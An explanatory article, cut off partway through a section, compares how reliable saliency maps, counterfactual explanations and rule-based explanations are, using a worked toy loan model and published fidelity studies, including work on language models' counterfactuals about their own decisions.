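# Are saliency maps and counterfactual explanations as reliable as rule-based explanations under the same tests?

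## What saliency maps, counterfactuals and rules each say about a model

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network can see the network's inputs and outputs, but the computation between them depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers call such a model a black box. An explanation method is a program that takes the model, usually with one of its predictions, and returns something short enough for a person to understand.

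Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, sort explanation methods by what they return. Their categories include saliency maps, which give each input feature, such as a pixel or an applicant's income, a number for how much it matters to the prediction. They also include counterfactual explanations, which are changed inputs, usually close to the original, that get a different prediction, and rule-based explanations, which are if-then conditions on the features that are supposed to imply the prediction. An applicant refused a loan might receive a number for each feature, a description of a slightly different applicant who would have got the loan, or an if-then rule. It is not obvious how to compare the reliability of such different outputs, and researchers have mostly tested each kind in its own way.

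### A small loan model

A model that makes a yes-or-no decision can be described as a function and a threshold. The function takes an input x, a list of feature values, and returns a score. The model makes one prediction if the score is at or above the threshold and the other if it is below.

A model small enough to work through by hand makes the differences between explanations easier to see. Suppose a lender computes the score

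z = income − debt²

and approves an application when z is at least 0. Incomes spread evenly over the range from 0 to 4 and debts, independently, over the range from 0 to 2. The boundary between approval and refusal is then the curve on which income equals debt squared, and one in three of all possible applicants falls on the wrong side of it. One of them has an income of 2 and a debt of 1.5. Her score is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, a narrow refusal.

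Nobody needs help to understand this formula, which is why it is useful. Every explanation of it has a truth to stand beside.

### Saliency maps

The basic saliency map comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The paper starts with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image. The weights of that function are the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each input feature, and one backward pass computes them all. The map shows the absolute value of each pixel's slope or, for colour images, the largest absolute value among the pixel's colour channels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

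For the loan model, the gradient is (1, −2 × debt), which is (1, −3) at the applicant's position. A small increase in debt therefore lowers her score about three times as much as the same increase in income raises it. The gradient changes with debt, so someone with a debt of 0.5 has the gradient (1, −1).

A slope can also be zero where a feature matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance.

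Several refinements try to repair this or to turn slopes into contributions. The simplest multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. The applicant gets (2, −4.5). Setting her debt to zero would actually raise the score from −0.25 to 2, a gain of 2.25, which is half the estimated 4.5 because the score is not linear in debt. A feature whose value is zero always gets zero, however the model uses it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as 0, a classifier that correctly spots a black ball on a white background yields a map on which the ball never appears.

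Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the slope at one point by the average slope along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. For feature i the attribution is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. With an applicant who has no income and no debt as the baseline, the loan applicant gets (2, −2.25), which sums to her score of −0.25 exactly. The price is a dependence on the baseline. Measured from the average applicant, with income 2 and debt 1, her attributions become (0, −1.25): income now contributes nothing, because hers is average. Both answers are correct for the comparison they make, and a reader who does not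 know the baseline cannot tell what they mean.

SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint. On real image classifiers, gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues found that the slope for a single pixel can swing sharply between images that no human eye could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times and average the resulting maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

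where M is the gradient map and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range and saw little gain beyond 50 samples. On the loan model it changes almost nothing, since the slope varies evenly with debt and the noise averages out. With 50 samples and σ = 0.2 the entry for debt would typically miss −3 by about 0.06. How they judged the method matters more for what follows. Having no ground truth, they looked at maps for 200 images and asked which ones seemed visually coherent.

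Grad-CAM is the odd one out, because it works inside the network and not on the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built it for convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of activations (feature maps), each responding to some pattern at each location. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of the feature map Aₖ in the last convolutional layer, averages over the cells to get one weight αₖ for the map, and then computes

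heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The ReLU discards regions that count against the class. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. It still separates the cat from the dog in a picture of both, which pixel-level gradients do badly. The loan model has no convolutional layers, so Grad-CAM can't be applied to it.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that the European Union's data protection regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, and that companies had reasons not to disclose how their models worked. They proposed telling people what change in their circumstances would have led to a different decision. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. She can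 act on this information or use it to contest the decision, though it doesn't show her how the model works internally.

To find such a statement, a computer holds the model fixed and searches over inputs. Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x′ here stands for the counterfactual, y′ for the score it should reach, and d for a measure of distance. The left-hand term pulls x′ towards the desired score and the right-hand term pulls it back towards the original. In practice the program solves for x′, raises the weight λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, since a search of this sort can get stuck in a poor local solution.

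With ordinary straight-line distance, the loan applicant's nearest approved neighbour has an income of about 2.03 and a debt of about 1.42, so both features change slightly. Wachter and colleagues preferred to divide each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, and add up the results. With deviations of 1 for income and 0.5 for debt, the nearest counterfactual becomes (2, 1.41). Only the debt changes, so the explanation to a customer is shorter. Sums of absolute changes tend to produce such sparse counterfactuals.

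The choice of distance can distort counterfactuals much more than that. In one of their experiments, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and counterfactuals showed what would have brought each student to the average. Plain squared distance strongly favours changes in earlier grades, because these have a much smaller range than exam marks. One student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an impossible 8.4. When each feature was rescaled by its spread, the same student needed a 2.9 and a much higher exam mark for the same network. The problem is worse for images, where a change too small to see can flip a classifier's output. Other researchers study these changes as attacks, called adversarial perturbations, but they also meet the formal definition of a counterfactual.

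A single counterfactual may ask for something the applicant cannot do. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore look for a set of k at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

where the cᵢ are the counterfactuals and yloss penalises those that fail to get the wanted prediction y. The last term rewards variety. K is a table of similarities, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant is zero when two counterfactuals coincide and grows as they move apart. For the loan applicant a useful pair would be "debt 1.41, income unchanged" and "income 2.25, debt unchanged".

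DiCE's penalty also has a built-in margin, vanishing only when the model's raw score (before any conversion to a probability) reaches 1 on the wanted side. If z is that score, an applicant with an income of 2 has to reduce her debt to 1, so DiCE can return counterfactuals well beyond the boundary, whereas Wachter's would sit right on it. Since the search may fail, each counterfactual needs to be checked for validity (whether the model really gives the changed input the promised prediction), which takes one call to the model. DiCE remains in use, and a recent review, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), lists it among current methods and describes it as well suited to finance and health care.

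### Surrogates and rules

Another way to explain a complicated model is to fit a simple one, called a surrogate, to its outputs and read the surrogate instead. The best-known surrogate method produces no rules, though people often speak of surrogates and rule-based explanations as if they were the same thing.

That method is LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It first describes the input as a row of switches, one for each word of a text or patch of an image. It then turns off random selections of them, runs the model on each altered input u, and gives each result a weight π(u) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally it fits a linear function g to the switches u′ so as to make

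Σ π(u) × (f(u) − g(u′))²

as small as possible, with a cap on the number of features that g may use. The explanation is the list of g's coefficients. It looks just like a saliency map, though it comes from fitting and not from a gradient.

The loan applicant has two features that can be switched on or off, income and debt. If "off" means a value of zero, there are only four inputs to try, and the weights 2 and −2.25 fit all four scores perfectly. These weights equal the integrated gradients for the zero baseline, but that match depends on the score being a sum of separate terms for income and debt. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method's variants, notes that in tabular data a feature can also be replaced by values drawn from a distribution. If the surrogate is then a linear function of the actual values of income and debt, a narrow, symmetric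 neighbourhood around the applicant gives slopes close to 1 and −3, like the gradient. A neighbourhood wide enough to weight all applicants equally gives 1 and −2. Someone has to choose the width, and a reader can't tell from the coefficients which width was used.

Anchors, from the same three researchers, explains a prediction with a rule and does not fit a surrogate model. The rule, called an anchor, is a condition that holds for the input and nearly guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features have. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the workshop paper that introduced the idea, defines a rule's precision as the probability that the model gives the same prediction for a random input that satisfies the rule. The method searches for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 1 − ε, where ε is usually 0.05. Coverage, the share of all inputs that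 satisfy the rule, tends to shrink as the rule gets longer.

Checking every combination of conditions would take too long, so the search is greedy. It begins with an empty rule and keeps adding whichever condition raises precision most. Suppose the candidates for the loan applicant are "debt at least 1", "debt at least 1.42" and "income at most 2". The empty rule has a precision of 1/3, the overall refusal rate. Alone, the three conditions reach 7/12 (about 0.58), 0.74 and 0.53, so the search takes "debt at least 1.42". Adding "income at most 2" brings precision to 1, and the search stops. The result is

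debt at least 1.42 and income at most 2, so refused

with a coverage of about 0.15. The shorter rule "debt at least 1, so refused" covers half of all applicants but is wrong about five in twelve of them.

Nobody can compute those exact figures for a real model. Anchors estimates precision from samples and uses a statistical bound to decide when one condition is better than the others, so its guarantee is probabilistic. It also needs someone to supply the candidate conditions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists as a limitation that continuous features must first be put into bins, which can create arbitrary thresholds. If the bins split debt only at 1, the method could not produce the rule above. The better-known version of the method, in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), keeps the high-precision requirement and calls the rules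 local "sufficient" conditions.

LORE fits a surrogate model and takes rules from it. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, thought LIME's random sampling took too little account of where the model's prediction changes. LORE generates its samples with a genetic algorithm, which starts from copies of the input, swaps and mutates feature values over ten generations, and keeps the variants that stay close to the original. One run favours variants with the same prediction as the input and another favours variants with the opposite prediction, so the final thousand or so samples lie close to the boundary between the two predictions, on both sides. LORE then fits a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests on features, to these samples. The path that the input follows through the tree is the rule. Among the paths that end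 in the opposite prediction, those with the fewest tests that the input fails become counterfactual rules. In an example from the paper, an unemployed 22-year-old asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule is that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000 are refused, and one of the counterfactual rules is that a clerk with a car gets the loan.

These counterfactual rules are true of LORE's tree, which only approximates the model. Suppose the tree for the loan applicant refuses debts of 1.42 or more and approves anything lower. LORE turns this rule into a concrete counterfactual by moving the input just across the split, for example to a debt of 1.419. The tree approves that debt, but the lender's score is 2 − 1.419², or about −0.01, so she still gets no loan. Wachter's search checks the model itself at every step, so this mistake would be visible.

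TREPAN, the oldest method of the group, fits one tree to the whole model. It queries a trained neural network and grows the tree from the outputs, so every path from the top of the tree to a prediction is a rule about the network (Craven and Shavlik, 1995, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*).

| Method | What it returns | Surrogate? | Rules? | Scope | What it needs from the model |
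|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based maps | a number per feature or region | no | no | one input | gradients |
| Wachter's objective, DiCE | one or more changed inputs | no | no | one input | gradients, as published |
| LIME | coefficients of a linear function | yes | no | one input | outputs |
| Anchors | one if-then rule | no | yes | one input | outputs |
| LORE | a rule and counterfactual rules | yes | yes | one input | outputs |
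| TREPAN | a decision tree | yes | yes | whole model | outputs |

### Local and global explanations

The "scope" column shows whether an explanation is local or global, a distinction that often causes confusion when people compare scores. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation is meant to hold for any input the model might receive. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the LIME paper that a feature can matter locally but not globally, or globally but not locally, so a good explanation of the decision on one loan applicant may be a bad explanation of how the lender's model works overall.

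Global explanations have to describe more of a model than local ones do. The boundary of the loan model is a curve, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate it in steps, so a closer fit takes more steps. Guidotti and colleagues found the same problem on COMPAS, a set of records about American criminal defendants and their risk scores. The trees that LORE fitted around single defendants were fewer than five tests deep on average, while a single tree covering all defendants was twelve tests deep.

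Rules have an advantage over other local explanations because they define which inputs they cover. Anyone can check whether a second applicant has a debt of at least 1.42 and an income of at most 2. The gradient (1, −3) and LIME's coefficients don't define such a range, so to compare LIME with Anchors in the workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had to choose one for LIME. They decided that an explanation covers every input within some chosen distance of the original. A counterfactual, taken literally, covers only one input besides the original.

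Rules are often called more reliable partly because they score high on fidelity. A rule or a tree makes predictions about other inputs, and fidelity is how often those predictions agree with the model's. Craven and Shavlik reported high fidelity for TREPAN's trees, and Guidotti and colleagues reported that LORE imitated black boxes more accurately than its competitors. Mothilal and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that explanations drawn from surrogate models "lie" about the original model to some degree, while counterfactuals are always truthful because they are direct outputs of the model. Each side has picked a standard that its own kind of explanation meets almost by construction, which leaves open whether rules are more reliable when saliency maps, counterfactuals and rules all face the same tests.

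## Agreement with the model's outputs

Fidelity, the measure behind most claims that rules are reliable, comes from research on neural networks in the 1990s. Researchers who wanted to turn a trained network into a set of rules needed to know whether the rules still described the network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's 1995 survey of rule extraction techniques treated fidelity as separate from accuracy. Craven and Shavlik measured the fidelity of TREPAN's decision trees as the share of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer, which is still the usual method.

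Accuracy is agreement with the truth, such as whether borrowers repaid. If a lender's network wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, a decision tree that explains the network faithfully has to refuse her too. A tree that approves her is more accurate but less faithful. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) extracts rules from large collections of decision trees and chooses among them partly by their precision against the labels in the data, so a rule can score well on precision and still misdescribe the model.

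### Global fidelity, local fidelity and precision

Write f(x) for the model's prediction and g(x) for the prediction that a reader would make from the explanation. Global fidelity is

Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

where x is a random input from the whole population. For the loan model, a tree that refuses every debt of 1.42 or more and approves the rest agrees with the lender on about 80 per cent of applicants. But a "tree" that approves everybody agrees on 67 per cent, because the lender approves two applicants in three. A fidelity score means little without the score of the best constant answer beside it.

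Local fidelity is the probability that the explanation's output matches the model's for inputs near one particular x. LIME's distance weights are one way to define "near". When the model returns a score rather than a decision, researchers usually replace this probability with the average squared difference between the two outputs.

A rule's precision is also a kind of local fidelity. The explanation predicts the same output for every input, and the rule's condition determines which inputs count as near.

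### One measure for rules and gradients

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, use this likeness to put several kinds of explanation into one form. They define a local explanation at x as a pair: a region R that contains x, and a simple classifier g on that region. Two numbers describe the pair:

local loss = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R]
local mass = Pr[x′ in R].

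For numerical features, Anchors returns a box and a constant prediction inside it, so its local loss is one minus its precision and its local mass is its coverage. A gradient describes a linear function, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat as valid on a small ball around x. They treat LIME in much the same way, with an extra step that makes the features binary.

Both numbers are necessary. If R contains only x, a constant that repeats f(x) has a loss of zero but gives the reader no new information. If R is the whole input space, g has to replace the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat the mass as a property of an explanation, not a mark of quality, and don't say which mass is ideal.

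Agreement with the model can depend heavily on the region where it is measured, as it does for the loan applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1.5. Her gradient (1, −3) and her score of −0.25 give the linear function income − 3 × debt + 2.25, which predicts approval when its value is 0 or above. The table compares this function with the constant answer "refused" on two balls and on the regions of two rules from the loan example. The larger ball is just large enough to contain every applicant.

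| Region | Local mass | Local loss of "refused" | Local loss of the linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| Ball of radius 2.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Debt at least 1.42, income at most 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt at least 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The linear function is never worse than the constant, even on the regions the rules cover. The longer rule scores perfectly because it covers a region where the model refuses everyone. Identifying such a region is useful to the reader, but it is not evidence that a rule follows the model more closely than a gradient does.

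This lender's model has a smooth boundary and only two features, so a linear function suits it. A model built from decision trees would reverse the result, because its output is constant within regions and jumps at their borders. The gradient would be zero at nearly every input, while a rule that assigns a constant to a box of inputs would have the same form as the model's output.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg score a method over many inputs by fixing a tolerance γ and reporting the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ. An average would hide the difference between a method that fails badly on a few people and one that is mediocre for everyone. They consider a low loss necessary but not sufficient for trust. Outsiders who see only predictions and explanations often can't estimate the loss.

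### Gradients, LIME and SHAP as approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular saliency methods each find the linear function g that minimises the average loss ℓ(f, g) between the model f and g over random variations of the input x₀. The methods differ in how they vary the input and in what g has to match.

One of the eight is a form of SHAP, a widely used method by Lundberg and Lee that divides a prediction among the features. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, in which each feature's share is its average effect when the features join in random order. The version called KernelSHAP finds these shares by fitting a linear function to inputs with some features switched off, as LIME does. If k of the M features are on, the input gets the weight

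(M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k))

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces an exact fit in those two cases.

For the gradient methods, g has to match the model's gradients rather than its outputs. For SmoothGrad, the loss is the average squared distance between w, the vector of weights in g, and the model's gradient at each noisy copy of the input. The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the best w is the mean of these gradients, which SmoothGrad returns. As the noise shrinks to zero, this mean approaches the plain gradient.

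| Method | How the input varies | What g has to match | Result for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | random noise added | slopes | (1, −3) |
| Gradient | noise shrinking to zero | slopes | (1, −3) |
| Integrated gradients | all features multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes | (2, −2.25) |
| Gradient × input | the same, with numbers close to 1 | slopes | (2, −4.5) |
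| LIME | random features set to zero, nearer inputs weighted more | outputs | (2, −2.25) |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, with the weights above | outputs | (2, −2.25) |

So methods can disagree about one prediction without any of them being wrong. Some popular maps don't fit the scheme, including Grad-CAM and maps that drop the sign of the gradient, such as the original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues. They don't fit because a function with only positive weights cannot reproduce a model in which debt counts against the applicant.

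Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, however, leave SHAP out of their scheme because they see no clear region or local classifier for it. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because KernelSHAP does fit a function, but only a function of on-off switches. For the loan applicant, it uses the model's outputs for four cases: the applicant herself, and the same woman with no debt, with no income, and with neither. It doesn't test other values, such as a debt of 1.42. Han and colleagues concede that fitting a function of switches to a model with continuous inputs is not true function approximation. Their example is a sine wave that is zero at both x₀ and 0, so a method that tries only those two values finds a flat line.

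One proposed test for choosing among explanation methods is whether they recover the model when it is linear. The gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's weights. The other methods in the table return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so their numbers change from one applicant to the next even though the model applies the same weights to everyone.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be good in every neighbourhood. Let G be the class of simple functions on offer, and let d(f, G) be the distance between the model and that class:

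d(f, G) = min over g in G, of the max over x, of ℓ(f, g, x)

The quantity d(f, G) is the worst error of the best simple function in G. In the loan example, if G is the set of linear functions and the error is the absolute difference in score, the best choice is income − 2 × debt + 0.5. Its error is never more than 0.5, and no linear function has a smaller worst error, so d(f, G) is 0.5.

The theorem takes an explanation g* that has a small error throughout some neighbourhood of x₀. There is always another neighbourhood of x₀ in which the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G). The proof builds it:

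1. Find the input at which g* has its largest error, and call it x_adv. For the applicant's gradient the error is (debt − 1.5)², which is largest for somebody with no debt, where it reaches 2.25.
2. Draw a straight line from x₀ to x_adv and sample inputs evenly along it. This is the new neighbourhood. In the example, it consists of people with the applicant's income and a debt between 0 and 1.5.
3. The line includes x_adv, so the largest error on it is the largest error that g* has anywhere.
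4. Since g* is a member of G, its largest error cannot be smaller than the lowest value that any member of G achieves, and that value is d(f, G) by definition.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error in the new neighbourhood, and the average error there may be small. The new neighbourhood may also extend far from x₀, to inputs that nobody asked about. And if the model belongs to G, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem doesn't imply that there is any error. But the proof doesn't depend on what G contains, so it also applies to the constants that rules use. If x_adv is any approved applicant, the constant "refused" is wrong somewhere on the line from x₀ to her. A rule avoids this error only because its condition excludes her.

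On a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had marked as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. The methods that multiply features or switch them off did best when those features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. The way a test varies the input therefore largely determines which method scores best.

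### What fidelity can mean for a counterfactual

A counterfactual consists of one input and one prediction, so its agreement with the model is its validity, which is either 0 or 1. One could treat a counterfactual as a single-point region, and a valid one would have zero loss and zero mass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg dismiss single-point explanations as worthless, but they mean the point x, whose prediction the reader already has. A counterfactual gives the reader a new prediction, but it falls outside their definition because the region has to contain x.

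White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, score counterfactuals on a graded scale. Following early work on rule extraction, they argue that an explanation is unsatisfactory without a measure of its fidelity. Their method, CLEAR, starts from an input and changes one feature at a time until the model's prediction flips, which gives the true distance to the boundary along that feature. It then fits a regression to about 200 artificial inputs between the original input and the boundary, and solves the regression equation to estimate that distance. The fidelity error is the difference between the estimated and true distances.

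In one example, a network gave a patient a 69 per cent probability of diabetes. The regression predicted that the patient's rescaled glucose value would have to fall by 0.512 to bring the probability down to 50 per cent. The fall actually needed to get that output from the network was 0.557, so the error was 0.045.

The same calculation applies to the loan applicant's gradient. Her linear function puts the boundary at a debt of 1.4167, and the true boundary is at 1.4142. The error is only 0.0025, but if she reduces her debt to 1.4167, her score is still −0.007 and she still gets no loan, so the counterfactual is invalid. The error is much larger for an approved applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 0.5. His gradient (1, −1) implies that he would be refused only at a debt of 2.25, which is more than anyone in the population owes. The lender would refuse him at 1.42, so the gradient is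 exact at his own position but misplaces the boundary by about 0.84.

White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME on five data sets and counted the share of estimated distances that were within 0.25 of the true distance. The share was between 12 and 30 per cent for LIME and between 39 and 80 per cent for CLEAR. Adding the true boundary points to CLEAR's regression raised its share to between 55 and 99.8 per cent, but CLEAR is scored on those same points, so the lower figures make the fairer comparison. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME was not designed to predict distances, but they argue that anyone who thinks an explanation should answer "what if" questions has to accept the test.

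Their most useful result is that CLEAR's regression can have high fidelity over a neighbourhood and still give poor answers about what would change the prediction. In one run on census data, the regression had an adjusted R² of 0.97 and classified 98 per cent of inputs correctly, but only 59 per cent of its distances were within the threshold. White and d'Avila Garcez left Anchors out of the comparison because a rule for the current prediction gives no basis for estimating where that prediction flips.

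### Counterfactuals that language models write about themselves

Researchers can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models this question after having them predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible combinations of values, so they could ask for a prediction on every one and knew each model's decision boundary exactly. They tested each counterfactual by giving it to the model in a fresh conversation.

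With no further instructions, the models nearly always wrote valid counterfactuals, but they changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 wrote valid counterfactuals every time, but on the housing task it overshot the nearest valid one by an average of 42 per cent of the span of the data. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the data 46 per cent of the time. A reader who learns that the largest house is expensive learns almost nothing about how the model judges the original house.

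When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all models and tasks, only 15 per cent of counterfactuals made the smallest valid change.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the counterfactuals failed. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures. When they reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91 per cent of the failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic did not explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which compared distances almost perfectly. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt to predict its own behaviour, and the model often referred to the boundary as if it belonged to another system. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised validity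 only from 21 to 23 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Some of the difference between the studies may be because swapping "terrible" for "great" is a much easier way to change a classification than finding the right floor area. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text rather than to the nearest edit that would have worked, so their numbers don't show whether the larger models change more than they need to. The models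 in both studies are now old, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current ones.

When the prompt told the model to name its reasons before editing, the edits matched human annotations better but flipped the prediction less often. The edits were less faithful even though they looked more sensible, which is a warning about how people judge explanations.

Validity also needs adjusting for models that answer differently from one run to the next. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a certain edit to a prompt changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers make the edit and count the claim as true if the frequency moves by 50 points or more, and false if it moves by 15 or less. One true claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often a model misstated the function's range.

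### How rules have scored

LORE's reputation comes from experiments that Guidotti and colleagues published in 2018. They trained a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine on each of three datasets, which contained census, credit and criminal-justice records. Their simplest measure, hit, is whether the surrogate and the model make the same prediction for the input being explained. LORE beat LIME in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model, with scores of 0.90 to 1.00 against LIME's 0.82 to 1.00.

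Hit is a minimal test of agreement with the model. Anchors always passes it because its rule repeats the model's own prediction. LORE scored 0.90 for the random forest on census data, so for one person in ten, its rule predicted a different outcome from the model's.

LORE's average fidelity was much higher, at 0.993. But Guidotti and colleagues computed it on the same artificial inputs they had used to fit each tree, so it measures how well a tree fits its training data. A fresh sample from the same neighbourhood would have been a harder test. The counterfactuals did far worse than the rules. When the researchers gave the model a counterfactual from the tree, the model and the tree agreed only 59 per cent of the time on average. Surrogate trees can evidently describe one side of a boundary well without locating the boundary precisely.

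In the newer paper *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool that answers questions about a decision tree by solving systems of linear constraints. To explain another model, ReasonX first needs a surrogate tree. To compare rules from such a surrogate with rules from Anchors, they trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small trees, on census data. They then fitted one surrogate to the whole model and took rules for 100 people from both the surrogate and Anchors.

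| Method | Required precision or confidence | People who got a rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 0.887 | 0.234 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 0.930 | 0.174 |
| ReasonX, tree depth 3 | 0.80 | 81% | 0.964 | 0.607 |
| ReasonX, tree depth 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 0.979 | 0.694 |
| ReasonX, tree depth 5 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.967 | 0.511 |
| ReasonX, tree depth 5 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.988 | 0.602 |

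ReasonX appears to win on both precision and coverage. However, it gives no rule when the surrogate disagrees with the model or isn't confident enough, so its averages leave out between 8 and 30 per cent of the people, presumably the difficult cases. A stricter requirement ought to produce narrower rules, as it does for Anchors, but ReasonX's average coverage goes up because the people with narrow rules drop out. A fair comparison would average Anchors over the same people. State and colleagues also took the Anchors figures from the Anchors software, which may not have used the same sample of inputs. They don't claim to outperform specialised methods. Anchors also fell short of its own target, with an average precision of 0.930 when the user had asked for 0.95.

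State and colleagues also compared ReasonX with DiCE. With the depth-3 tree, ReasonX's counterfactuals were on average 0.065 away from the original, against 0.82 or more for DiCE. This distance is the sum of the changes in all features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. But ReasonX measures the distance to the surrogate's boundary, and the surrogate agreed with the model on 92 per cent of inputs. The comparison doesn't report how many of these close counterfactuals would also change the model's output. Given LORE's 59 per cent, users would most want to see that number, which ReasonX can estimate separately.

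### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even if a rule passes all of these tests on fresh data, the model may not produce its outputs for the reason stated in the rule.

A second hypothetical lender scores applicants as 1 − debt and approves those who score 0 or above. Half of all applicants owe more than 1. The records also show whether each applicant has a second credit card, which the model ignores. Having the card correlates with high debt, so 98 per cent of applicants either have the card and are refused or don't have it and are approved. The surrogate "refuse anyone with a second card, approve the rest" therefore has a global fidelity of 98 per cent, and the rule "has a second card, so refused" has a precision of 98 per cent and covers half the population. These figures are better than most in the table above. Yet no applicant could change the decision by giving up the card, and the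 surrogate is wrong for all of the 2 per cent whose card and debt don't match.

The fidelity score depends on where the test inputs come from. If the tester pairs the debt of one random applicant with the card status of another, the link between the two features disappears and fidelity falls to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Methods that vary features independently can therefore catch the mistake, but they judge explanations partly on combinations of features that few real applicants have. A surrogate tree fitted to real records is less protected against the mistake. It would probably still use debt here, because debt fits slightly better, but it could not distinguish debt from card status if the two matched in every record.

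A gradient map handles this case correctly, giving debt a slope of −1 and the card a slope of 0. So does a counterfactual checked against the model, because rerunning the model without the card still produces a refusal.

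## Features that suffice for a prediction and features that could change it

A rule and a counterfactual can both be true of the same decision and still name different features. The loan applicant's rule, "debt at least 1.42 and income at most 2, so refused", means her debt and income together are enough for a refusal. The counterfactual "approved with a debt of 1.41" means changing her debt alone would be enough to reverse it. People would ordinarily call both of these reasons for the refusal, so it is easy to judge one by a test suited to the other.

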